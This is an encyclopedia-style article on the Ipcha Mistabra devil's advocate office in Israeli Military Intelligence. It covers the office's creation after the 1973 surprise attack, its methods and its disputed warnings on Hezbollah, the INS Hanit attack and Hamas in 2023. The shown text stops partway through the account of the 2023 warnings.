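# Ipcha Mistabra: the devil's advocate office in Israeli Military Intelligence

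## The 1973 surprise and the creation of the office

Ipcha Mistabra is the popular name of the Control Department (in Hebrew *mahleket ha-bakara*), a small office in Israeli Military Intelligence whose staff write papers arguing against the service's own assessments. The phrase is Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely" and comes from the Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and debate, where scholars use it to reverse an opponent's reasoning. The Military Intelligence Directorate, known as Aman, is part of the army but also writes the main intelligence assessments for the prime minister and the cabinet. Its Research Division does most of that work, and the Control Department's job is to tell the division and its readers where the division may be wrong.

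Israel created the office in 1974 in response to the previous year's war. On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together at two in the afternoon. The attack surprised both the government and the general staff, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) at first had to hold off much stronger forces, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *Agranat Committee*. Israel had the upper hand by the time the war ended on 24 October, after heavy loss of life.

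### The argument that ruled out war

In November 1973 the cabinet set up a commission of inquiry, which Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court, chaired. Its first report, which the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report* dates to 1 April 1974, traced Aman's error to a set of assumptions that went by the name of "the conception", in Hebrew *konseptzia*. The Agranat Commission (1974) stated it as two premises:

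1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
2. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

Aman's analysts believed that Egypt did not yet have such an air force. From these points they concluded that neither country was about to attack. The conclusion followed from the premises, but the first premise, that Egypt would need to bomb airfields first, was wrong. Egypt had planned a limited war in which its army would cross the Suez Canal under the cover of ground-based anti-aircraft missiles, which made such bombing unnecessary. The commission judged that the conception had by then become obsolete in practice.

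Anyone who held both premises had already excluded war, and so assumed that troops at the border were there for some other reason. In the days before the attack, the analysts received numerous warning reports, and the forces along the two fronts were unprecedented in size and deployment. Aman explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as a large exercise like those Egypt had held before. It began to lose confidence on Friday 5 October, but its summary still put the probability of war at "low", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 on Saturday morning, the head of Aman, Major General Eli Zeira, reported from new intelligence that war would begin at 18.00 that day, but it began four hours earlier.

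The forecast did more damage because Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. It also found that, because the army relied on the promise, it had never worked out a detailed plan for regular troops to meet an attack on both fronts without the reserves.

At least one officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, read the build-up differently. He followed the Egyptian army for the intelligence staff of Southern Command, which was responsible for the canal front. On 1 October he wrote that the exercise might be a cover for real preparations to attack, and on 3 October he submitted a second paper with further signs that did not fit an exercise. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not distribute the papers and left their argument out of the command's own intelligence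 report. Nobody had refuted the argument, but it never reached anyone with the power to act on it. Zeira learned of the papers only months after the war.

Brigadier General Arye Shalev, who ran Aman's research, told the commission that he had treated the conception flexibly and had been ready to re-examine it from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with his department's papers and found that his assessments had never departed from the conception. Shalev may well have believed what he said. If so, his intention to re-examine the conception was not enough, and someone else would have to do it.

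The commission recommended that Zeira, Shalev and the chief of staff, David Elazar, leave their posts, but it did not find the defence minister personally at fault. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2022) describes a continuing dispute in Israel over whether the intelligence officers or the politicians bear the blame. To the extent that the politicians do, reforming Aman's analysis could not have fully solved the problem.

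### What the commission asked for

In 1973 Aman was the only body in Israel that did intelligence research, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all relied on a single assessment. The commission considered this a serious fault and recommended giving Aman competitors. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025) lists four recommendations on intelligence: an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the military, a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry with responsibility for political analysis, a research unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), and an Aman limited to military matters. A 1963 commission had already proposed the adviser and the stronger Foreign Ministry unit, but the government at the time did not act on most of its proposals.

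The State Comptroller of Israel's *היבטים על יחסי הגומלין שבין גופי המחקר שבקהילת המודיעין* (1999) reviews how the country's intelligence research bodies work together. The passages it quotes from the commission's report call for fundamental changes in Aman's structure, clear rules on sharing information and a plurality of assessments. Neither those passages nor Roll's list mentions a devil's advocate.

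Aman probably created the office itself, in response to the commission's criticism but not on its instruction. Popular accounts often credit the commission with the office, which is right in a loose sense. The fullest history is *פרקליט השטן* (*The Devil's Advocate*, 2023), published by the army's publishing house, Maarachot, and written by David Sternberg (a former head of the department), David Siman-Tov (not the lieutenant of 1973) and Doron Matza. It attributes the office, the "different opinion" document and the competition between research bodies to the same trauma and to the commission's conclusions. But the commission wanted rival assessments from people who did not answer to the head of Aman, whereas the office gave him a critic on his own staff. An internal critic also threatened Aman's dominance much less than the commission's proposals did, though whether anyone considered that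 in 1974 is a guess.

The commission's proposals had mixed results. Yitzhak Rabin, prime minister from 1974, did define the job of an intelligence adviser. According to his 1975 definition, quoted by the State Comptroller, the adviser was mainly to promote pluralism and confrontation between assessments, and to alert the prime minister to warning signs. This role was much like that of a devil's advocate at the national level. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, Kuperwasser (2007) explains that the post did not last because all three intelligence services opposed it and successive prime ministers did not want a go-between. Roll reports a more political explanation from Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad during the war. Zamir said that two senior ministers did not want Rabin to have so much authority over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

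The Foreign Ministry and the Mossad built up larger research units, and for the first time the government explicitly asked them to compete with Aman on strategic and political questions and to criticise it. Kuperwasser notes that the IDF's regional commands also began to produce analyses that competed with Aman's. But according to the State Comptroller, the Foreign Ministry's unit had been declining since the early 1980s and had almost disappeared, while the Mossad's slowly grew. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, took on main responsibility for assessing Palestinian affairs only in 1988, after the first Palestinian uprising had begun.

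Access to information was a further obstacle. The Agranat Commission had expected the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad to base their assessments on what they collected themselves. A follow-up committee under Zamir reversed this within the year, reasoning that a second opinion is of little use from someone who has seen only part of the material. In 1999 the services were still arguing over what to share. A critic inside Aman can get the material much more easily, which is probably the best argument for putting one there.

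The other internal reform addresses what happened to Lieutenant Siman-Tov. Any analyst in Aman may write a "different opinion" document that disputes the conclusions of their own department. Unlike the devil's advocate, who argues because it is his job, the author of such a document believes what it says. Kuperwasser, who headed the Research Division until 2006, writes that senior officers do not criticise analysts who use this right. He concedes that analysts seldom use it, and suggests that the official assessment may already have absorbed their views by the time it is finished. He may be right, but analysts would also seldom use the right if junior officers thought it risky, and they would not tell the head of the division that.

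### The department as an institution

Maarachot dates the creation of the office to 1974. The list of archive documents in the Maarachot book, which includes a summary of the first year's work dated 18 November 1975, supports that date. By then Aman had a new head, Shlomo Gazit, who served from 1974 to 1978 according to the online directory Powerbase. But the same list contains an order of the day for the establishment of a Control Department, which the office of the head of Aman issued on 12 March 1984, when Ehud Barak, later prime minister, held the post.

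These two dates largely settle a disagreement over whether the office sat inside the Research Division or directly under the head of Aman. The 1975 summary is titled "Control in the Research Department", using the division's name at the time, and a 1979 paper on control work came from the office of the assistant for research to the head of Aman. So for the first ten years control was a function within the research staff, and its practitioners worked for the people they criticised. From 1984 it was a department established by order of the head of Aman, and its heads took matters to him. The archive holds records of meetings between the department's head and the head of Aman from 1986 and 2007, and a letter between them from 2011. This reading rests more on the titles of documents than on a charter, and control and research were never fully separate. In 1987 Efraim Kam, who had written "rules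 of the game" for the two functions three years earlier, wrote a paper on how the boundary between them was blurring.

| Period | Position of the office |
|---|---|
| 1974–1984 | A control function within Aman's research staff |
| From 1984 | A separate department with a direct line to the head of Aman |

The head of the department is a colonel, one rank below the brigadier general who heads the Research Division, and his direct access to the head of Aman has to compensate for his lower rank. According to Kuperwasser, the department's memos go straight to the office of the head of Aman and to all major decision makers, so the Research Division cannot hold them back as Gedalia held back Siman-Tov's. He describes its staff as very experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, whom the analysts respect. At least two of its heads, Yaakov Amidror and Amos Gilad, went on to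 run the Research Division, so the post does not necessarily end a career. Besides criticising the division's papers, the department writes on its own initiative about drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely.

Kuperwasser describes the quality of the staff without giving their number, but everyone agrees that the department is small. Treger, in *הבקרה בעידן המידע* ("Control in the Information Age"), a chapter of the Maarachot history, writes that it is falling further behind the research apparatus in specialist knowledge and in its capacity to go through the material. It cannot cover every subject or keep pace with events. It has broad access to information, since one of its methods is to read all the available intelligence independently, but in practice that access also depends on the researchers' goodwill. According to the Maarachot history, a department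 that antagonises the researchers risks losing its place in their working discussions, and then its papers miss facts and arrive too late.

The Research Division remains responsible for the assessment. The department can present a contrary case to the same readers, but it cannot amend or block what the division writes. It normally studies the enemy and challenges assessments that are nearly finished. Some of its heads also wanted to examine Israeli operations, intelligence collection or the build-up of forces, but they struggled to gain either the legitimacy or the expertise to do so. The department does such work occasionally, when its superiors assign it.

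Relations with the researchers were prickly from the start. On 22 October 1984, seven months after Barak's order, the department circulated a warning about options for action that Aman was discussing. Six days later the assistant for research replied with a paper entitled "Proportions". A document from July 1986 is titled "A (superfluous) control note". Aman surveyed the control function that same year, and proposals for the department's organisation followed in 1987 and 1988. The Maarachot article divides the five decades into four periods, with ups and downs that followed the attitude of each head of Aman. According to the article, the department's effectiveness depends on the trust between its head and the head of Aman. This dependence is awkward because the department's work includes telling the head of Aman that he is wrong. Attempts to establish similar control in the Mossad and Shin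 Bet, and a joint body for all the services, had little success.

The latest large change came when Tamir Hayman, head of Aman from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department a civilian body. Kobi Michael reports this in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), his review of the book for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, but gives no evidence of the decision's effects. "Civilian" presumably refers to the staff, because the department stayed within Aman. Civilians do not depend on promotion boards, which should make blunt criticism easier, but they may carry less weight with officers.

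### The names

Few people like the office's official name, *bakara*, which can mean control or supervision and which some English texts translate as "comptroller department". The Maarachot article complains that the word sounds mechanical and shares a root with *bikoret*, criticism, so it suggests a pedant who finds fault in hindsight. "Devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where for nearly four centuries an official argued against proposed saints. "Red team" is a Cold War term for a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. According to Michael, the article prefers "red team" and rejects the other two names, but its introduction only calls "red team" the more interesting name, then treats all of them as synonyms or techniques with a common purpose.

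The office is also called "the tenth man", a name from the zombie film *World War Z*, in which an Israeli agent explains that when nine advisers dismiss a threat, the tenth must argue that it is real. The actual department has no such rule. It is a permanent office that chooses what to challenge without waiting for a consensus.

The nickname "Ipcha department" has stuck because for many years the department's best-known product was the ipcha document, a formal paper that argues the opposite of the prevailing assessment, whether or not its author believes the argument. The nickname is a little misleading, since the department also writes papers that give its real opinion.

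## How the department builds a counter-argument

Nearly everything public about the department's method comes from people who have practised it. David Sternberg, the department's former head, wrote the Maarachot history with Doron Matza, who had run the department's counterpart in Shin Bet's research unit, and David Siman-Tov, who had served in Aman. They interviewed 17 people between May 2020 and March 2022, including former heads of the department and of Aman, and drew on papers in the department's archive. The head of Aman backed the book and awarded it his 2022 prize for creative thinking.

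Such testimony is good evidence of what the staff try to do, what rules they set themselves and where they think they fall short. But the people telling the stories also chose them, so the testimony is weak evidence of how often the staff follow the rules, and weaker evidence of whether the method changes anyone's mind. The chapter of case studies in the Maarachot history opens with a warning that each story is one side's testimony and makes no claim to historical precision. The stories that embarrass the department deserve more trust. One concerns the Syrian nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. In late 2006 a few analysts in the Research Division were arguing, correctly, that Syria was building the reactor, while the department judged Syria's nuclear work to be at an early stage.

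Sternberg and his co-authors describe the department's work through three decisions that the staff make for each task: whether to test the evidence or the larger picture, what position to take relative to the prevailing assessment, and what to publish and how. The department has questioned assumptions, compared cases with earlier ones and set rival hypotheses against each other, but any analyst can use these techniques, so they don't explain what is special about its work.

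### Evidence or the larger picture

Intelligence officers have traditionally assumed that their questions have true answers, which they can find by collecting facts. The classic example is the list of signs that a country is about to attack. The country has to mass infantry, armour and air defences, bring weapons into working order, move up fuel, food and medical supplies, prepare roads, and perhaps get a great power's consent. If enough of these signs appear, the analyst warns of war.

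In the early 2000s, along with systems theory and design thinking, a different view spread in the IDF that analysts always see the enemy through Israeli eyes and that their job is to help commanders understand how they could change the situation. A critic using the older approach checks whether the facts support a claim, while one using the newer approach asks whether the whole picture makes sense, including Israel's part in it. Checking facts alone might not have helped in 1973, when analysts had plenty of warning signs but used a theory to explain them away.

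The Maarachot history illustrates the choice with an argument about the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. Some Israeli intelligence officers held that Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had started and directed it. They believed he used a visit to Jerusalem's Temple Mount by Ariel Sharon, then leader of the opposition, to create a crisis and win political gains. Others thought that events had dragged Arafat along. Yossi Ben-Ari, a senior Aman officer, spent about a month shut in a room, going through all the intelligence for proof that Arafat had ordered attacks or set off the uprising. He found none and concluded that the Aman leadership's claim was unjustified.

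Ben-Ari had chosen to test the evidence. How much his result proves depends on how likely Aman was to pick up an order from Arafat if there was one, and the Maarachot history does not rule out a gap in collection. His search also could not settle the weaker charge that Arafat let the violence spread because it suited him, which would have required no order. A critic examining the larger picture would have had to ask what each side stood to gain and how Israel's own actions had affected the Palestinians.

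Whether Arafat initiated the second intifada is still disputed. Avner Barnea, a former senior Shin Bet official, writes in an article for Maarachot that many professionals in Aman and Shin Bet believed he had not. Most decision makers believed he had, and this largely shaped Israel's response. Israel Hayom's column *The Second Intifada* also treats it as known that Arafat had planned the war years before. Ben-Ari's report took a month of careful work, but according to Americans for Peace Now's *Who started the second intifada*, it never reached Israel's decision makers.

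### Four places to stand

In 2017 two officers of the department published an article distinguishing four stances a critic can take towards the prevailing assessment. The Maarachot history adopts and expands their scheme.

| Stance | Relation to the leading argument | Product | Direction of reasoning | Dominant quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipcha (opposite thesis) | Opposite argument | Complete thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
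| Shadow assessment | Parallel argument | Complete thesis | From the particular to the general | Rigour |
| Alternative thinking | Different argument | Complete thesis | From the general to the particular | Creativity and imagination |
| Peer review | Closer study of the existing argument | Series of observations | From the particular to the general | Rigour |

Suppose the Research Division writes that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer. The ipcha writer collects every observation, assumption and argument for the opposite claim and deliberately ignores the evidence against it, much as a lawyer makes the best case for a client and leaves the verdict to the judge. Readers need the division's full case as well, because a minister who read only the ipcha document would be badly misinformed.

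In a shadow assessment the staff give their real opinion. They work from the same intelligence as the researchers, interpret it independently and see whether they reach the same conclusion. If the two assessments differ, the decision maker knows which points to discuss. If they agree, he can be only a little more confident, because two teams that read the same reports will share any error in them. This stance demands the most from a small office, since the staff need to know the material almost as well as the specialists.

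Alternative thinking means asking a question that the researchers have not asked. The staff look for blind spots, which may be subjects on which Aman lacks information without realizing it, or subjects on which it has information that nobody has put together. In peer review, the staff keep to the existing argument and report its strengths, weaknesses and unclear points, as an academic referee would. They do not have to decide whether its conclusion is wrong.

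The two officers say the department has used all four over the years, in a mix that depended on Israel's situation and on who headed the department.

### What goes into an ipcha document

An ipcha document has to begin with a short statement of the reasoning that currently prevails in Aman or the Research Division, because the author must state a view before constructing its opposite. Insiders call this statement the "mistabra paragraph". The Maarachot history describes writing it as the main difficulty in getting started, because researchers often write vaguely or mix several arguments together.

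The sentence "the likelihood of war has risen because of possible miscalculation" could describe a rise from 2 to 4 per cent or from 40 to 80, so a reader cannot tell whether war is likely. "Miscalculation" also makes the outcome depend partly on what Israel does. No event could show the analysts to be wrong. If war breaks out, they can point out that they warned of a higher likelihood. If it does not, they can reply that they never called war probable, or that their warning prevented it by making Israel more careful. An ipcha author would first have to get them to commit to a claim such as "war this year is unlikely", and then argue that it is likely.

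The Research Division's assessments of Syria show the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2011, three months after the uprising there began, the division judged that Bashar al-Assad's regime would probably not survive, while the department argued in a series of papers that it would. That was a real disagreement, which events could decide. A year later the division listed five scenarios without saying how likely each was: Assad survives and fights on, the state collapses into anarchy, the country splits into small regions, an outside settlement replaces him, or an internal coup does. Nearly anything that could have happened would have fitted one of the five. (Assad held on until December 2024. The Maarachot history concedes that the department was not necessarily right for the right reasons.)

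Sometimes the department finds the prevailing view written down in an assessment, or a decision maker sends it a specific question. Otherwise its staff have to reconstruct the view from presentations and conversations, or take a version of it from the press, academics or foreign diplomats. If they reconstruct it, the researchers may reply that they never held that view.

After the opening paragraph, the document contains information, assessments and arguments, like any other research paper. Its author only has to convince Aman that the opposite view is plausible, not that it is true. If Aman finds it plausible, Aman has been too confident in its own assessment and should re-examine it.

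Despite its nickname, the department writes only a few ipcha documents a year among many dozens of papers, according to the Maarachot history. Their rarity gives them weight, and so does a procedure that the department issued in 2008 on the instructions of Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman. Unlike the department's other papers, an ipcha document obliges the Research Division to reply in writing and the head of Aman or of the division to chair a discussion of it.

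The procedure did not always work. In 2010 Yadlin asked for an ipcha document on Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak was in poor health. The Research Division expected power to pass to someone within the existing leadership, and thought a military coup or a takeover by the Muslim Brotherhood unlikely. In its paper of 25 August, the department argued that Egypt's security establishment did not want power to pass by inheritance, and that pent-up public anger would erupt when Mubarak died or was close to death, allowing the generals to take over. The department asked for a response, but the division circulated none and held no formal discussion.

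On 17 January 2011, the officer in charge of the division's southern section invited the department to present the paper to his analysts. The analysts asked the presenters what they personally expected. The presenters agreed that an orderly succession was highly likely, but they considered the danger from mass protest greater than the analysts did. The revolution began eight days later, and Mubarak fell in February.

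The department's argument was closer to what happened than what its own staff believed. This is some evidence for the ipcha form, since an author who wrote only what he believed would have given the protests less space. But the argument was hardly a correct forecast, because the department had linked the unrest to Mubarak's death, and he was still alive. The meeting also exposed a weakness of the form. An audience can easily dismiss the argument when it hears the advocate agree with the prevailing view.

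Analysts outside the department have also used the form to raise unusual ideas with less risk to their reputations. In January 2006 a major in the Research Division, whom the Maarachot history calls Y., suggested in writing that Syria was building a reactor. He believed the hypothesis was worth pursuing but was afraid of looking ridiculous, so he labelled the paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of ipcha.

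### Provoking the researchers or working with them

The Maarachot history describes two opposite ways of presenting an argument so that readers will take it seriously.

The provocative approach relies on competition. The staff pick up tips in the corridors, consult outside experts and former senior officers, and publish their findings without warning the researchers. They aim to shock and annoy people, because a researcher who feels threatened will look harder at his own work. But the department loses access and goodwill, which it depends on because it is small.

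When the department works cooperatively, its staff accept requests for criticism from the researchers, set up joint teams with them or show them interim findings for comment. The researchers are then less likely to take the criticism personally. They may adopt it while they are still writing, so that the department changes the assessment without a public quarrel. But the much stronger research apparatus may win over the critics, who also find it awkward to say harsh things about people they work with every day.

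Working cooperatively also makes the department's value harder to judge. A quiet correction may leave no record, whereas a confrontation leaves a paper and perhaps an angry reply. Former heads can therefore claim, in some cases perhaps rightly, influence that outsiders cannot confirm or disprove.

The Maarachot history recommends enough friction to keep disagreements clear but not so much that they turn into battles of ego. This advice is sensible but does not tell a head of department what to do day to day. Kobi Michael's review for INSS identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that the department gets its standing from the system it is supposed to subvert.

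The staff also have to decide how much to write. If they criticise one subject repeatedly, the researchers who cover it stop believing the staff are objective. If they comment on everything, their papers carry less weight, and if they write too little, people forget the department exists. Some critics keep repeating one warning, as the Roman senator Cato the Elder did when he called for the destruction of Carthage. Others vary their subjects and make their case in conversation.

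### The missile that hit INS Hanit

Shlomo Kashi, who headed the department from November 1999, lectured to naval intelligence officers in April 2003. According to the Maarachot history, whose account of the lecture he helped with, he taught them to start with a hypothesis and then search the information for anything that confirmed or refuted it. They asked for an example and chose the question of whether Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed movement, had weapons designed for use against Israel's navy.

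The class first stated the prevailing view. Nobody knew of any coastal missiles in Hezbollah's hands, or even of radar-directed coastal guns, so the movement could do little more than fire ordinary artillery out to sea and hope to hit something. Kashi then asked three questions:

1. Did Iran have anything suitable to give Hezbollah? The officers answered at once that Iran manufactured coastal missiles.
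2. How would Iran respond if Hezbollah asked for them? It would hardly refuse, they said, since it gave Hezbollah whatever it requested and had already supplied rockets with a range of 250 kilometres.
3. Might Iran offer the missiles and Hezbollah turn them down? The class laughed.

Kashi concluded that Israel had either failed to collect information about the missiles or failed to understand the information it had. This conclusion was premature, because Hezbollah might not have had the missiles yet. Similar questions would make it seem that Hezbollah had almost any weapon Iran produced. His reasoning did justify a search, and he told the officers to reread the reports on the assumption that Hezbollah had the missiles.

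Back at his office he did this himself. He found several reports, received over a period of time, that Hezbollah had coastal missiles. Some stated or implied that these were C-802s, a long-range anti-ship missile. The next day he wrote to naval intelligence's research department, copying Aman's research offices, that the department's researchers did not seem to have absorbed this information and that the information had not reached operational units.

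Kashi received no answer and did not write to naval intelligence again, but he put the matter in a file of unsolved questions and returned to it every month. He found nothing new in the next three years.

Naval intelligence had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. Its researchers wrote that they already knew the reports, and that it made no sense for Iran to give such a sophisticated missile to a non-state terrorist organisation. They had the evidence but discounted it because of an assumption about Iran, much as had happened in 1973. Had they sent the reply, Kashi would have known which assumption to attack.

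On the morning of Friday 14 July 2006, two days after war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. One lieutenant colonel said that Hezbollah had coastal missiles, but his only support was a gut feeling. At midday he put his view in a letter to colleagues, including the head of the Control Department. The department had the evidence he lacked, but only hours remained to act on it, and the navy did not change its view of the threat.

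That evening Hezbollah launched its attack. One missile stuck on its launcher. An Israeli ship electronically diverted another, which sank a cargo vessel with an Egyptian crew. A third struck INS Hanit, a ship of the navy's most advanced class, and killed four people on board. It exploded against a crane at the stern, and a hit on the hull could have killed many more.

The next day Yadlin told Kashi that the navy's commander wanted to know why nobody had ever mentioned such missiles. Kashi told him about the letter, and a search of the offices turned up the unsent reply. Kashi expected the investigators to call him, but they never did. In October he learned by chance that the chief of staff was about to review the navy's inquiry, and he asked to attend the review. The inquiry team blamed the disaster partly on a lack of intelligence warning. Kashi described his letter, the chief of staff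 accepted the point, and the investigators redid the intelligence part.

By Kashi's own account, the department's contrary opinion had no effect on the navy until after four people were dead, though Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* lists the case among those in which it had an effect. His analysis was good, but he delivered it badly. He wrote once, got no reply and left the matter with the people he was criticising. The Maarachot history similarly concludes that the head of the department must feel responsible for what happens to a warning even outside Aman, where he has no authority. It adds that most of the reports came from one type of source, so a serious hypothesis in 2003 could have led collectors to seek confirmation from other types of source.

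### More material than anyone can read

Kashi could test his idea by going back and reading the reports, but this is getting harder. Treger, in her chapter of the Maarachot history, cites measurements from one collection organisation in 2010. It processed less than 1 per cent of the items in its databases and sent researchers less than 1 per cent of what it processed. The researchers found that only a few per cent of the items they received added anything significant. On these figures, at most a few items in a million added anything significant to what the researchers knew. A critic who reads everything the researchers have read, as Ben-Ari did, still sees almost none of what the organisation has collected.

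Software can go through far more information than people can, but it introduces errors that a reader of the final assessment may not notice. Treger gives the example of an algorithm that predicts who will carry out a terrorist attack. If engineers train it on data about people in custody for terrorism, it will learn that arrest is an important predictor of an attack, although in many cases the attack came before the arrest. Other programs work well in routine times but fail in an emergency, or repeat their own mistakes because engineers feed old results back into them. An enemy may also plant false data. Researchers who cannot explain how a program reached its result may trust the result simply because it is a number.

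The department has usually examined assessments that are almost finished, which is too late to catch such errors. Treger wants its staff to join earlier, when people are choosing the data and turning a research question into something a computer can measure. The Leiden post similarly proposes reviewing the algorithms themselves, on the grounds that unrestricted access to the raw material would now paralyse any devil's advocate.

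Treger also sees ways for a small staff to benefit from the same technology. They could search large data sets for anomalies instead of looking for a few decisive reports, or follow outside experts online for ideas that nobody in Aman is discussing. They could also analyse Aman's own papers, for instance by comparing the words it uses for probability with what later happened. All this takes technical skills that she says the department lacks, and time that its staff now spend on the enemy. To make up for the shortage of people, she proposes a "control network" of reviewers inside the various units. They would catch mistakes sooner, but they would work every day beside the people they were reviewing.

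## Two tests: Lebanon in 2000 and Hamas in 2023

Naval intelligence never answered Kashi's letter about the missiles that later hit INS Hanit. In two larger disputes, the department argued its case to Aman's leaders, but Aman kept its view both times. The first dispute was about whether Hezbollah would attack northern Israel after the Israeli army left Lebanon, and the second was about whether Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The department was closer to the truth than Aman in both, which is largely why the disputes are known outside Aman.

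### Would Hezbollah attack after a withdrawal?

In the 1990s Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon, the "security zone", together with an allied Lebanese militia. In February 1997, 73 soldiers died in a helicopter disaster on their way to bases there. The army was flying troops in because Hezbollah ambushed them on the roads. That September, 12 soldiers died when Hezbollah ambushed naval commandos. A protest movement, Four Mothers, campaigned to bring the army home. Israel had no claim to the land but wanted to hand it over under a peace agreement. Syria, which controlled Lebanon, would not allow one unless it also reached a settlement with Israel.

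The fullest account of the argument inside Aman is a chapter in the Maarachot history. Shmuel Even and Shlomo Kashi, who headed the department at the time, helped write it, so it gives the department's side. It includes one opinion from the other side. Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the Research Division, used to say that Lebanon was the department's greatest success and its only one.

Aman expected that if Israel left Lebanon without Syria's consent, attacks would increase and move into Israel itself, causing far more Israeli casualties than staying did. Aman's senior officers also argued that a withdrawal would be one of Hezbollah's greatest achievements, which Palestinians and Arab states would admire and try to copy.

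Even answered with an ipcha document on 27 March 1998. He claimed that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, "at least in the coming years". He argued that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had all wanted Israel out of Lebanon for a long time. Once it had gone, they would have no good reason to risk that gain, since heavy attacks inside Israel might bring the army back. The Shiites of southern Lebanon, who were loyal to Hezbollah, were waiting to rebuild after a long war. Syria risked little by letting Hezbollah fight in the security zone, but attacks inside Israel might provoke Israeli strikes on Syria. Syria also wanted the United States to stop regarding it as a sponsor of terrorism. Even believed this argument, although an ipcha document does not require its author to believe what it argues.

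On 13 May 1999, shortly before Ehud Barak won the election, Even issued a second ipcha document, which made the bolder claim that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border after a unilateral withdrawal. Aman's leaders and researchers discussed Even's documents in a series of meetings and rejected them.

Kashi, who took over in November 1999, had reached much the same forecast from nearly the opposite premise. He thought Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave. While Israeli soldiers stayed in Lebanon, Hezbollah could inflict steady losses on them and justify keeping its weapons. If they left, the Lebanese public would wonder what Hezbollah was for. Kashi had written this in 1997, in an earlier post, and again in a "personal opinion" paper in 1999. As head of the department, he repeated it in papers in February and April 2000.

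Both Even and Kashi expected Hezbollah to show restraint. Even's reason was that it would have what it wanted, and Kashi's was that it would have lost what it needed. A quiet border would be consistent with both explanations, so it could not show that the department understood Hezbollah. No intelligence reports supported Kashi's premise, and his opponents often used this against him in meetings.

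The difference between the two premises mattered in May 2000, when Hezbollah stepped up its attacks as the Israeli army prepared to withdraw. Aman's main explanation was that Hezbollah wanted to appear to have driven Israel out in humiliation. Kashi thought Hezbollah was trying to delay or prevent the withdrawal. He wrote this in mid-May and again on 18 May, and the history records no reply to his main paper. Aman had come close to his view on 4 May, when it judged that Hezbollah hoped to provoke a wave of violence that would make leaving harder. The former heads believe their argument had gradually influenced Aman, but its analysts could also have drawn that conclusion from the attacks themselves.

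The Research Division also produced its own ipcha document, which Captain Liat Levy wrote in response to a February 2000 request from the head of the division's northern section. She argued that Syria needed calm while Hafez al-Assad prepared his son Bashar to succeed him, and that an escalation would damage Hezbollah's place in Lebanese politics. The division's leaders discussed the paper properly in March but kept their assessment. Because the paper came from their own division, they could hardly have dismissed it as the department's pet theory. According to Amos Gilboa's 2016 book on the withdrawal, which the Maarachot history cites, the head of Aman asked Levy what she really thought, and she said she expected few attacks, but not "quiet and calm".

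### The reader who wanted to hear it

The papers were better received in the prime minister's office. Barak's military secretary, Brigadier General Gadi Eisenkot, and his intelligence aide kept him informed of the department's view, and the former heads say that this helped him in his discussions. But Barak had told the chief of staff early on that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without a Syrian agreement. The department probably gave him useful arguments for a decision that he had already made and the army opposed.

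Aman studied Hezbollah but left Israel's own options out of its assessment, and the head of Aman, Amos Malka, was not invited to the cabinet's discussion. Two officials who dealt with Lebanon, Uri Lubrani and Reuven Ehrlich, proposed a withdrawal based on Resolution 425, in which the UN Security Council had called on Israel to leave. This made the withdrawal coordinated in practice, so it differed somewhat from the event Aman had warned about.

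The army left in late May, several weeks ahead of schedule. The forecasts compare with what followed like this:

| Forecast | Claim | Result up to July 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Aman | More attacks, inside Israel, with far more casualties | Wrong |
| Even, March 1998 | Significantly fewer attacks, at least in the coming years | Right |
| Even, May 1999 | Hezbollah will not act against the northern border | Too strong |
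| Levy's own opinion, 2000 | Few attacks, but not quiet and calm | Right, and the most exact |

The verdicts rest on the former heads' statement that attacks on the border fell, but they give no count. Hezbollah concentrated its operations on Har Dov, an area that Resolution 425 did not cover and whose ownership Syria and Lebanon disputed. It abducted soldiers there in October 2000, less than five months after the withdrawal, and held occasional "battle days" to keep up the tension. A defender of the May 1999 paper could say that Har Dov was not part of the agreed border.

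On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah abducted the bodies of two soldiers, and a war followed. The former heads say that Hezbollah miscalculated and had not wanted a war. They may be right, but a forecast about border security has to allow for miscalculation by restrained enemies too. Even's first document holds up best on this point because he had limited it to "the coming years". Hezbollah also used the years after the withdrawal to build up its arsenal. Nobody can say how large the arsenal or the death toll would have been if Israel had stayed in Lebanon.

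Aman's argument about imitation has held up better. The second intifada began four months after the withdrawal. Even's documents dealt with the northern border, and the chapter does not come back to the Palestinians when it describes the aftermath. The timing proves little, since Palestinians had other reasons to revolt. Still, judging Aman only on the border, where it was wrong, ignores the possibility that it was right about the wider harm.

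### Four warnings in a week

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel in an attack that killed more than 1,200 people. Aman had judged that Hamas was deterred and wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the department had disputed this four times between 21 and 27 September:

- On 21 September he sent out a note.
- On 26 September he sent a second note and spoke at Aman's annual strategic assessment session.
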